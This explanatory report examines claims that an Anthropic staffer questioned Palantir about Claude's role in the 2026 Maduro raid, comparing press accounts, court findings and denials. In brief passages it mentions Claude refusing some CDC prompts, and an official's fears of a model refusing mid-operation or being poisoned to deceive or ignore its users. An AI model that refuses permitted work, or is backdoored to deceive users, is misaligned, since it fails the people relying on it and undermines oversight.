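# Anthropic's reported question about Claude's use in the Maduro raid

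## The raid, and how Claude reached the military

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company, makes Claude, an AI model that produces text and can carry out tasks when given the tools for them. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through software from Palantir, a data company with extensive Pentagon contracts. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February American news outlets reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. By then, according to most accounts, someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied raising any concerns. In March the government called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. One of the reasons it gave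 was that an executive had questioned a military operation.

How to interpret Anthropic's question depends partly on what the company could have known without asking, which depends on how the military ran Claude.

### The operation in Caracas

The US began bombing military targets in and around Caracas at about two in the morning, according to Long War Journal's *United States strikes Venezuela, captures President Maduro* (2026). The bombing was meant to suppress air defences while a separate force attacked Maduro's compound. At around half past four, President Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured Maduro and his wife and flown them out of Venezuela. They took the couple to New York, where Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug trafficking charges.

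Venezuelan officials reported at least 23 dead among their security forces, and the Cuban government reported 32 dead among its soldiers and intelligence officers. Civilians also died, and Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, lists a death in Catia La Mar, a poor coastal area just west of the Caracas airport. No Americans died, but about half a dozen US soldiers were injured, and one helicopter was hit but kept flying. The administration described the raid as a law-enforcement action with military support, while many Democrats called it lawless.

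### From Anthropic to a classified screen

In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, to offer its models to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* in the magazine Open. Claude first ran on a Palantir platform cleared for material up to the "secret" level. By public accounts, that made it the first large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it) to operate inside classified systems, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*.

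The agencies first used commercial versions of Claude, supplied through contractors. Drawing on a later appeals court opinion, Martinez (2026) reports in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* that the agencies used them to process classified documents, summarise threat assessments and translate intercepted material. Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security customers, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

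That date, and most of the reliable detail about the arrangement, comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued it on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply chain label, and it opens with a long statement of facts, nearly all of them undisputed between the company and the government. From these facts and from press reports one can piece together how a version of Claude gets from the company to a military user:

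1. Anthropic trains the model and supplies it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, meaning the company that holds the contract with the government. Its role in deployment ends there.
2. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model before anyone may use it in operations. They check its security and give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. It responds to the Pentagon's feedback.
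3. The approved model runs on a partner's systems. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, named Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform as the places where the government could get at Claude for classified work.
4. Palantir builds software for a particular purpose and puts the language model inside it, often to make the program easier to use or to search through data. Military staff open that software and meet Claude as one component of it.

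The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reports that by the time the dispute reached court, the military mainly accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, another Palantir product.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified and "controlled unclassified" information. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use, which later became the main point of dispute, were in force throughout, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a sign of security risk.

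By the time of the raid, the military had few alternatives to Claude for classified work, and possibly none. Axios, in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, reported in February that Claude was the only model from a major AI company on the Pentagon's classified platforms. Albergotti called it "one of the few" the same month. OpenAI, Google and xAI also had military deals, but for unclassified systems. In October 2026 Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

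### What Anthropic can see and do after delivery

According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot view the prompts that Pentagon staff type into Claude, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model is static, so it does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which is tested and then replaces the old one entirely.

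The commercial Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's much weaker version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The remaining limit is the usage policy, the contract terms that set out what a customer may not do with Claude. Lin described the policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

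The evidence for all this is about as solid as any in this affair, even though it comes from Anthropic's declarations about its own product. The government had a strong reason to contradict it, because its original case for the label relied on the idea that Anthropic could access deployed models, but it submitted nothing in rebuttal.

However, Anthropic still decides how each new model behaves before handing it over. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found Claude refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Claude could refuse those prompts without anyone at Anthropic watching. The federal appeals court in Washington later made a related argument against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over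 Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the majority's opinion as saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. This influence over future models does not let Anthropic see what a customer is doing with the present one.

So on the night of 3 January, nobody at Anthropic could have checked a log to see whether Claude was being used in the Caracas operation. The company could learn of a particular use only by asking, or from a customer, a contractor or, eventually, a newspaper. Palantir, which hosted Claude and dealt with the military users, was an obvious firm to ask.

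Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters that all use of Claude had to comply with the company's policies and that it worked "closely with our partners to ensure compliance". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the company was confident the military had followed Anthropic's policy in every case. Given Lin's findings, Anthropic had no direct means of checking this, so its confidence must have rested on what customers and partners reported.

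### Two usage policies

Many reports on the raid mention the bombing of Caracas alongside Anthropic's published rules. In a February article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026), the Wall Street Journal wrote that the mission included bombing several sites in the city. Its next sentence said that Anthropic's guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. A reader could easily conclude that the military had broken the rules.

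Those rules are for the general public, but the firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a less restrictive policy. According to Lin's order, as of January 2026 that policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, mount offensive cyber operations and carry out certain kinds of intelligence collection. Martinez, drawing on the appeals court opinion, adds designing weapons systems. Two original prohibitions remained. Customers could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, the court papers' term for what press reports usually call fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human supervision.

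Neither prohibition clearly covers a raid by American soldiers and pilots on a foreign leader's compound. To establish a violation, one would need to know that Claude was choosing targets with no human decision before the strike, and no report has alleged that. The contrast between the public guidelines and the bombing is therefore weak evidence that anyone broke Anthropic's terms.

The harder cases are those that come close to breaking the second restriction. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that the human supervision campaigners ask for is present if a model gathers intelligence to identify targets and people then finalize the list of what to bomb. He added that those people are still relying on the machine's selection, and that how carefully they check it is a separate matter. A military user could therefore stay within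 Anthropic's terms while using Claude for work quite close to targeting.

### The contract talks before and after the raid

The argument over these terms began months before US forces entered Caracas. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling. In September, as Albergotti reported, Anthropic annoyed White House officials by refusing to let contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

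In the autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military personnel access to commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. From 4 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language.

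Anthropic defended the weapons restriction mainly by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. If the law does have such gaps, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would permit the monitoring that falls within them. Amodei also offered more than once during the talks to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

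Military officials objected to a supplier having any say in how the Pentagon uses technology during operations. A senior official also told Axios that there was considerable grey area around the restrictions and that negotiating individual uses with a company was unworkable. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave this complaint some support when she told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means. But if the law is that unclear, a promise to stay within it also settles less than it seems to.

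Whether the raid was lawful is disputed. An "all lawful uses" clause does not settle whose reading of the law counts, and a supplier that had given up its own restrictions would have had little in the contract to rely on if it disagreed with the government's reading.

On 9 January, six days after the raid, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. According to Lin's order, he declared "Utopian Idealism" out and "Hard-Nosed Realism" in, in the title of a subsection on responsible AI. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

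Three days later, on 12 January, Hegseth said in a speech about GenAI.mil, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He did not name Anthropic, but Albergotti called the line a veiled reference to the company, and the Wall Street Journal also linked it to the administration's discussions with Anthropic. The Pentagon had made the same demand in the autumn and Anthropic had already refused part of it, so the remark need not have been a response to the exchange with Palantir, which most accounts also place in January.

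### What Claude did in the raid

The public evidence that the military used Claude on 3 January comes from unnamed people talking to reporters. The Wall Street Journal's article, as To Vima carried it, cites "people familiar with the matter" for the claims that Claude was used and that this happened through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon declined to comment. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude or any other model was used in any specific operation.

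Two sources with knowledge of the situation told Axios that the military used Claude during the active operation, not only in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, but the military had previously used it to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, so it may have done similar work in the raid. Axios was more cautious than the Wall Street Journal about how the military accessed Claude, and wrote that any link to the Palantir partnership was unclear. A few days later, Albergotti agreed with the Journal, reporting that Claude appeared, through Amazon's cloud and Palantir's platform, on the screens of officials who were monitoring the seizure of Maduro.

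Albergotti nonetheless thought that Claude "played no meaningful role" in the raid because, in his view, the technology was not yet good enough to justify so much concern. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of any custom application the company builds. That figure describes Palantir's software in general, and he gave no specific evidence about the applications in use that night. Even a component that makes up a tenth of a program can matter a good deal if it processes the incoming intelligence. His view is best taken as an informed guess. It is also compatible with what Axios heard, since a model can run throughout an operation and contribute little to it.

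Some retellings go further than the reporting supports. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's article, says the mission included "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The article as To Vima carried it mentions both the bombing and Claude, but does not say that AI helped with the bombing. The headline of Martinez's article gives AI a "key role" in the capture, but her first paragraph acknowledges that the technology's specific function remains undisclosed. She also repeats a White House correspondent's claim that the appeals court ruling confirmed Claude's involvement. By her own account, however, the court did not identify the operation it was discussing, and the references to Maduro came from press reports that Anthropic had put into the record.

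Officials have spoken more openly about other digital work behind the raid. In September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, credited the agency's cyber operations with the intelligence that let special forces locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing, as Matishak (2026) reported in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*.

The tasks that Claude performed in the Caracas raid have not been made public, and Anthropic may not have known them, because it cannot see its customers' prompts. The Wall Street Journal did publish a list of Claude's tasks for the strikes on Iran, which came some weeks after the Venezuela story broke. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the list as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

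## What Anthropic is said to have asked Palantir, and what it denied

The earliest stories about Claude and the raid do not seem to mention a question from Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on Friday 13 February, according to Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026). The copy in To Vima does not mention anyone at Anthropic contacting Palantir after the raid.

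Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, a Turkish newspaper's summary of the Journal's reporting, includes that detail and adds that, after the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude was used. Daily Sabah dates the Journal's report to Saturday, though that may only reflect the time difference, since Friday evening in New York is Saturday in Istanbul. The Journal probably added the line within a day or two of first publication. Two slightly later summaries, *WSJ* from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog and SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, include both that line and a denial from Anthropic.

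Axios changed its story in much the same way. Briefly, an aggregator, preserves what looks like the original headline, *Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude during Maduro raid*. The later headline mentions a "feud", and an editor's note says Axios updated the headline and story after hearing from a senior US official. "Anthropic asked whether their software was used for the raid to capture Maduro," the official told Axios, adding that the question had caused real concern at the Pentagon because it suggested that Anthropic might not approve.

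Axios learned of the question from a government official who chose to disclose it after the use of Claude was already in the news. The official was speaking during a contract dispute and said in the same comments that the Pentagon would reconsider its partnership with Anthropic. This is a good reason to be careful with the official's interpretation of the question. It is a weaker reason to doubt that anyone asked it, because the Journal reported it too, although its unnamed sources could have included the same official.

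### The accounts side by side

More versions followed over the next month. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, published two days after the site's first story, described one executive putting the question to another. Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, described the setting in which it was asked. Fox News quoted Pentagon officials, and Fortune (2026) repeated a version from The Hill, a Washington newspaper. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) also mentions the question briefly.

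Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract terms with Amodei, is the only named person to describe the exchange at any length. He did so on the technology podcast All-In, in *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). On 17 March he gave a shorter account in a sworn declaration, which Judge Lin summarises in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

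| Account | Who asked whom | When and how | What the person asked | On whose authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal, about 14 February | An Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart | After the raid | How the military used Claude | People familiar with the matter |
| Axios, 13 February, updated | "Anthropic" asked; no recipient named | No details | Whether the military used Claude | A senior administration official |
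| Axios, 15 February | An Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive | The Anthropic executive "reached out" | Whether the military used Claude | A senior administration official |
| Albergotti, 17 February | An Anthropic official spoke to a senior Palantir executive | Soon after the raid, at a regular check-in | No exact question; they "discussed the operation" | A senior Defense Department official for part of it; no source given for the rest |
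| Fox News, mid-February | An Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive | No details | Whether the military used Claude | Senior administration and War Department officials |
| The Hill, as told by Fortune, 21 February | A top Anthropic official asked a senior Palantir executive | The Anthropic official "reached out" | How the military used Claude | The Hill's reporting |
| Bloomberg Government, 23 February | Anthropic "had questions"; no recipient named | No details | How the military used its AI | No source given |
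| Michael on All-In, 6 March | An Anthropic executive asked Palantir | After the raid, by a call | Whether the military used Claude | Michael, who said Palantir told him |
| Michael's declaration, 17 March, in Lin's order | An unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor | During an operation the order does not name | Some "questioning" of Claude's use | Michael, under oath |

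The descriptions of the people are compatible, since an executive is also an employee, but they leave different impressions. "An employee" and "a counterpart" could be two people who talk every week about software, while "a top Anthropic official" sounds like someone speaking for the company. A question from someone responsible for Anthropic's policies would be better evidence of the company's position than an engineer's curiosity about how a model had performed. Nobody has publicly named either person, so readers can't tell from the published accounts which impression is more accurate.

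The accounts also differ on how the conversation came about. Michael told the podcast that one of Anthropic's executives "called" Palantir, which suggests a call made for that purpose. Albergotti says the subject came up at a regular check-in that Palantir holds with Anthropic. Both may be describing the same event, since a check-in can take place by phone. If they conflict, Albergotti's version deserves more weight, because the regular check-in is a specific detail that someone must have given him, while Michael used "called" in passing in a conversation.

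When a host suggested that Anthropic had gone behind his back, Michael said he did not want to accuse the company of that. He explained that Palantir was the prime contractor and Anthropic its subcontractor. By his account, Anthropic put its question to the company through which it ordinarily supplied the military.

None of the accounts gives an exact date for the exchange. Albergotti says it happened "soon after" the raid and dates the start of the conflict to early January, which would put the exchange roughly a month before the press reports. If that is right, whoever asked was not responding to those reports.

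Michael's memo of 2 March, which set out the reasons for the supply chain label, fits this timing awkwardly. It lists Anthropic's complaints and conduct in what looks like chronological order, and "finally" comes to the questioning of Claude's use, after the "final weeks of negotiations" and the company's hostile dealings with the press. That order would put the questioning in February or later. But on the podcast a few days after the memo, Michael called the question that followed the Maduro raid the "trigger point". The word "finally" may only introduce the last item on a list. Or the memo may refer to a different conversation, since neither the passage that Lin's order quotes nor the order's summary of Michael's declaration names the raid. January remains the best-supported date for the exchange about Maduro.

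Fewer people are known to have confirmed the story than the number of reports suggests. Fox News attributes to a senior administration official the same words that Axios had already published. Its War Department official also describes how the question "was raised" in a phrase that closely matches one in Axios's second article. The two outlets may well have spoken to the same person, or to people repeating an agreed line.

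As far as anyone has reported, none of these officials heard the exchange either. By the Pentagon's own account, a Palantir executive heard the question, drew a conclusion from it and told the Pentagon. Michael said that Palantir told him, so the officials who spoke anonymously in February might have been repeating what he had passed on. The Journal's "people familiar with the matter" could have had more direct knowledge of the conversation than the officials did, or less.

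Michael's account has the advantage of being on the record, but his podcast appearance also included at least one claim that did not hold up in court. When the hosts asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was using, Michael said that the company "held the control plane" and agreed that it could change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He could be wrong about that and still be right about what a contractor told him. However, the show was friendly, a host introduced him as an old friend, and nobody pressed him on the words Anthropic's executive had used.

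### Whether, how and should

Someone at Anthropic could have asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid, how it used Claude, or whether it should have. Asking how would imply that the person already knew or assumed the military had used Claude. Published accounts often conflate these questions, although only the last could be an objection to the operation.

In the officials' version, Anthropic asked whether Claude was used in the raid. This version appears in both Axios articles, in Fox News and on the podcast, where Michael gave the question as "was our software used in that raid". He complained that the answer was classified information, an objection that applies however the person asking felt about Claude's involvement. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, but clearance alone does not entitle a company to know about every operation that uses its product.

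In the Journal's reporting, the question was how Claude was used, though summaries of that reporting word it differently. ForkLog says the employee asked what role the model played, SAN says the employee asked how it had been deployed, and Pirate Wires (2026) says someone wanted to know "specifically how" the military used it. A person who asks this already believes that the model was used. The question could also be entirely practical, about which tasks Claude performed or whether it coped with them. The Hill's version, as Fortune relays it, is more ambiguous. It says the Anthropic official contacted Palantir "to question how Claude was used", which could mean asking about the use or criticising it.

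No account quotes anyone at Anthropic as asking whether the military should have used Claude. Disapproval always arrives as someone's inference:

- The official who spoke to Axios on 13 February said that the question indicated Anthropic "might not approve".
- Two days later a senior official told Axios that it was "raised in such a way to imply that they might disapprove".
- Albergotti writes that the Palantir executive "gathered" from the exchange that Anthropic disapproved.
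- On the podcast, Michael said Anthropic was implying that the use of Claude might have violated its terms of service.

The explanation the official gave Axios has little to do with tone, although a person in the conversation may hear a reproach that a transcript would not show. The official said Anthropic might disapprove "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". An outsider might give that reason for expecting Anthropic to object, but it does not report anything Anthropic's executive said. The terms that applied to the Pentagon did not rule out an operation simply because soldiers fired weapons in it.

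Michael told the podcast that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he read the existing contracts and found that they barred using the model to plan a kinetic strike, meaning an attack with bombs or other physical weapons. He spent months negotiating over exceptions. That experience may explain his more specific claim, about the terms of service, since someone who had been through it could easily take a question about a raid as a question about a breach of contract. Yet his memo described the use that Anthropic had questioned as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract with the prime contractor. If he was referring to the raid and was right about the contract, an Anthropic executive who knew the terms had no obvious breach to complain about.

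Retellings tend to say that Anthropic raised concerns, without mentioning that this was an inference from a question. Fortune's article opens by saying that Anthropic "reportedly raised concerns" about the use of its model in the raid. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) similarly describes the Pentagon as claiming that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir. In Axios's first story, the official had said only that Anthropic asked a question, and had drawn an inference from it.

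Michael's sworn account left unclear what the executive was asking about. Lin noted that the government's record does not show whether the questioning concerned Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the matter, or something else.

### What Palantir has said

Palantir could settle much of this, since by every detailed account Anthropic asked a Palantir executive, but the company has said almost nothing. It did not immediately respond to the Journal or Reuters when the story broke, and Fox News could not reach it for comment.

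Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke about the wider dispute twice in March. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports his remarks at a conference held by the investment firm a16z. Karp attacked technology companies that take white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. He then said there was "a lot of subtlety here behind the curtain" and that he had been "heavily involved" in it, specifically in what can be deployed and where. These remarks place him in the discussions about Claude's use, but they do not show whether he knew of the exchange or agreed with the colleague who is said to have reported it.

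About a week later, at Palantir's conference, Karp told Mathews that the company was "legitimately still in the middle of all this" (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*). He said he had held numerous discussions with everyone involved, but would not describe them because he did not want to "out conversations" or "bash people". He did want to make clear, regarding the surveillance restriction, that there was "never a sense" that the Pentagon would use these products inside the United States.

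Palantir has neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic asked about the raid, or that an executive was alarmed. This is weak evidence of what happened at the meeting, because Palantir has good reason not to contradict the Pentagon, its customer, or embarrass Anthropic, its supplier. Karp said in the same interview that the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI models, which puts him closer to the Pentagon than to Anthropic on the contract dispute. But Palantir's products also relied on Claude, and Gioino points out that losing the model would force the company to rebuild parts of its platform in the middle of contracts.

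The Pentagon's case against the question largely depends on Palantir's alarm, which the public knows about mostly from Pentagon officials. Albergotti had talked to people at Palantir and may have had a source there for his description of the check-in. But he cites a Defense Department official for both the executive's alarm and the report to the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's changing denials

Anthropic's first recorded answer appears in an early version of the Axios story, which a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reposted. In it, an Anthropic spokesperson says, "Anthropic didn't make any such call to the Department of War."

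This denial rules out little beyond a phone call from Anthropic to the Pentagon. At that stage the official had not said whom Anthropic had asked, at least in the words Axios printed, so a reader could easily assume it had asked the Pentagon directly. The spokesperson's phrase "such call" suggests that Axios had asked about something of that kind. The denial would still be true if someone had asked Palantir instead. The spokesperson may have directly answered a slightly wrong question, or may have given a convenient answer.

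Axios later replaced that sentence with a fuller denial. In the version now on its site, the spokesperson says that Anthropic has "not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations" with the Pentagon. The spokesperson says it also has not discussed this with industry partners, "including Palantir", except in "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The editor's note is the same in both versions and does not explain the change, since it mentions only the official's comments. By Axios's 15 February article, the new wording was Anthropic's standard answer, sometimes without the words "including Palantir". Omitting them does not change the meaning, since Palantir is an industry partner.

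"This" in the statement refers to the use of Claude for specific operations. Read literally, the exception allows that Anthropic did discuss specific operations with partners, as long as the discussions were routine and strictly technical. One could also read the statement more loosely, to mean that the company talks to its partners about software and that operations do not come up. The looser reading would be reasonable if Anthropic had said this once, in a hurry. But it gave nearly the same wording to several outlets over several days, and it could have dropped the exception at any point.

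If the statement is true, even on a literal reading, nobody at Anthropic went to Palantir specifically to ask about Maduro. Nobody raised with Palantir whether the raid was ethical, legal or compliant with the usage policy, even at a routine meeting. The statement would still be true if an engineer had asked at a check-in how the model performed during the operation.

On 15 February the spokesperson added that Anthropic's conversations with the Pentagon had been about its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, "none of which relate to current operations". This claim is about the contract talks with the Pentagon, not about what anyone said to Palantir.

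Anthropic gave its most forceful denial to Semafor. A spokesman called the outlet's account of the exchange "false" and said that the company had not discussed this with partners or "expressed concerns to" them, again outside routine technical discussions.

It is unclear what the spokesman meant by "false". Albergotti's account contains several claims: that there was a regular check-in, that the two people discussed the raid, that the Palantir executive came away with an impression of disapproval, and that the executive told the Pentagon. The spokesman could call the account false if any important part of it was wrong. He may have meant that no such conversation took place, or that it did but Palantir or the Pentagon misrepresented it. The sentence about technical discussions seems to fit the second meaning better, because someone who believed the subject had never come up would hardly need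 the exception.

The new words about concerns rule out an Anthropic employee telling Palantir, outside technical talk, that the raid was troubling. Because the exception for technical talk covers these words too, they do not quite rule out a technical concern, such as a worry that Claude was not reliable enough for a task. Lin later said the government's record left this possibility open, among others.

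Amodei's own statements came later and are worded differently. Axios reports that he met Hegseth on 24 February and denied that Anthropic had raised such concerns, or had even broached the topic with Palantir beyond "standard operating conversations". That phrase is Axios's paraphrase and would cover more than strictly technical conversations. In a public statement two days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" and had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Someone could ask about an operation without objecting to it, and in the passage Lin quotes from this statement, Amodei does not say whether anyone did.

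He had taken a similar position before the dispute became public. On 15 January, less than two weeks after the raid, he wrote to Michael that Anthropic's proposed restrictions came from its understanding of how its models behave, and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations. The email is useful because he wrote it before he had any press story to answer. But it is about the contract, and the chief executive's view in January does not establish what someone else at the company said to Palantir.

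Anthropic never says in these statements that nobody at the company asked Palantir about the Maduro raid. That would have been the simplest denial, if it were true and the company knew it. Anthropic may not have been sure, since a spokesperson cannot vouch for every remark in meetings between two companies that work together. Secrecy might also have shaped the wording, because the company would not comment on Claude's use in specific operations, and a detailed account of what its staff had asked would have come close to doing so. Even so, by 17 February Anthropic had had several days to find out what was said, and it kept the exception.

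### Whether both sides could be telling the truth

At a hypothetical check-in in mid-January, an Anthropic manager who handles the Palantir partnership says, "We saw the news about Caracas. Was Claude running on that, and did it hold up?"

Most of the published accounts would then be accurate. The Journal would be right that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how Claude was used, which would be the second half of the question. The officials would be right that Anthropic asked whether the military had used it, and Albergotti would be right about the check-in. The Palantir executive might sincerely have taken the remark as disapproval, since Anthropic was known for its restrictions and was refusing to drop two of them. If the meeting fell after 9 January, Hegseth had also just ordered the Pentagon to demand contracts without such limits. In that atmosphere, even a neutral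 question from a supplier could sound critical.

Anthropic's statements would mostly hold up too, because in this case there was no call to the Pentagon, the check-in was routine, and the manager neither expressed concern about the raid nor objected to anything. The problem is the phrase "strictly technical". Whether a model held up under heavy use is a technical matter, but whether soldiers used it to capture a president is a fact about a military operation, even if one has to know it before asking the technical question. Anthropic could defend the phrase, though the word "strictly" would make that harder.

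The word "false" is harder to defend. If the conversation happened roughly as Albergotti described it, and only the executive's impression was mistaken, a fair answer would have been that Palantir had misunderstood. Calling the whole account false would then mislead readers, even if the spokesman was thinking of the charge of disapproval.

If the manager asked only whether the military had used Claude, with no follow-up about performance, the officials' version would be exactly right about the wording. Anthropic's version would depend on calling that question about a classified operation technical, which is a very loose use of the term.

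A question about compliance would be worse for Anthropic. If the manager had asked whether the raid stayed within the usage policy, Anthropic's denial would be untrue, because contract terms are not a technical matter. It would also support Michael's version, since he said the question implied a possible breach. But the manager might still have had no objection to the raid, since companies often check on compliance hoping to hear that customers are following the rules. Anthropic said publicly that it worked with its partners on compliance, and unless those conversations stayed entirely general, it is hard to see how they could always have been strictly technical. This is probably the weakest point in Anthropic's account, whether or not anyone mentioned Maduro.

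Open criticism of the raid is the only version that cannot be reconciled with Anthropic's account, because it would make both the spokesman's statement about concerns and Amodei's statement about objections untrue. There is little evidence for it. Officials described the exchange to several outlets and had every reason to repeat anything damning, but none has quoted a critical remark. Michael, who had the most to gain from a clear objection, described a question and what he took it to imply.

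It is also possible that nobody asked anything, and that Palantir or the Pentagon turned some other remark into a question about the raid. Anthropic's denials do not commit it to this, and the Journal's report of a question about how Claude was used makes it less likely. (Anthropic's lawyer later accepted the government's version in court for the sake of argument, which is not an admission that it was true.)

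The most likely account is that someone at Anthropic asked a question at an ordinary meeting and thought it unremarkable, but the person at Palantir who answered did not. This account requires the fewest people to be lying, which is a reason to prefer it but is far from proof. It is also easy to mistake for Anthropic's own position. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, wrote that the company "has characterized the inquiry as routine". But in its published denials, Anthropic used "routine" to describe technical discussions with its partners and never acknowledged an inquiry.

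## How the Pentagon took the question

The Palantir executive who heard Anthropic's question passed it on to the Pentagon. A War Department official told Fox News that the executive did so because the way Anthropic asked it alarmed him and suggested that the company might disapprove of Claude's use in the raid. The official who spoke to Albergotti described a larger worry, that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in a military operation. These worries differ because a company can disapprove of what a customer does and still deliver the product. It is unclear which one the executive expressed.

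The report reached Emil Michael, who told All-In that Palantir had "a trusted relationship with the department" and was alarmed enough to tell him. He said he immediately thought about the next operation: "what if this software went down, some guardrail kicked up, some refusal happened". He took this to Hegseth. He said it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership of the Pentagon" to see how much they might depend on one software provider with no alternative.

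Michael also said the company might shut the model off, or a rogue developer might "poison" it so that it tricked its users or ignored their instructions. Including the outage and the refusal he had already mentioned, he described at least four different failures, and only a deliberate shut-off has much to do with what an Anthropic executive thought about the Caracas raid. The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic before January. The company had been selling to the most sensitive parts of the military for some time, and Michael had been reading its contracts since August.

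He gave no date for his conversation with Hegseth. If the exchange with Palantir took place soon after the raid, about a month passed before any official mentioned it publicly, and Michael and Amodei kept negotiating during that time.

### Eleven days of threats

The public reaction began on 13 February, after the press reported Claude's part in the raid. The senior official who told Axios about the question also said that the Pentagon would need to "reevaluate" its partnership with any company that would jeopardize "the operational success of our warfighters in the field".

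Two days later, a senior administration official told Axios that "everything's on the table", including ending the relationship. The official said there would have to be "an orderly replacement" for Anthropic, but conceded that this would be hard because the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work.

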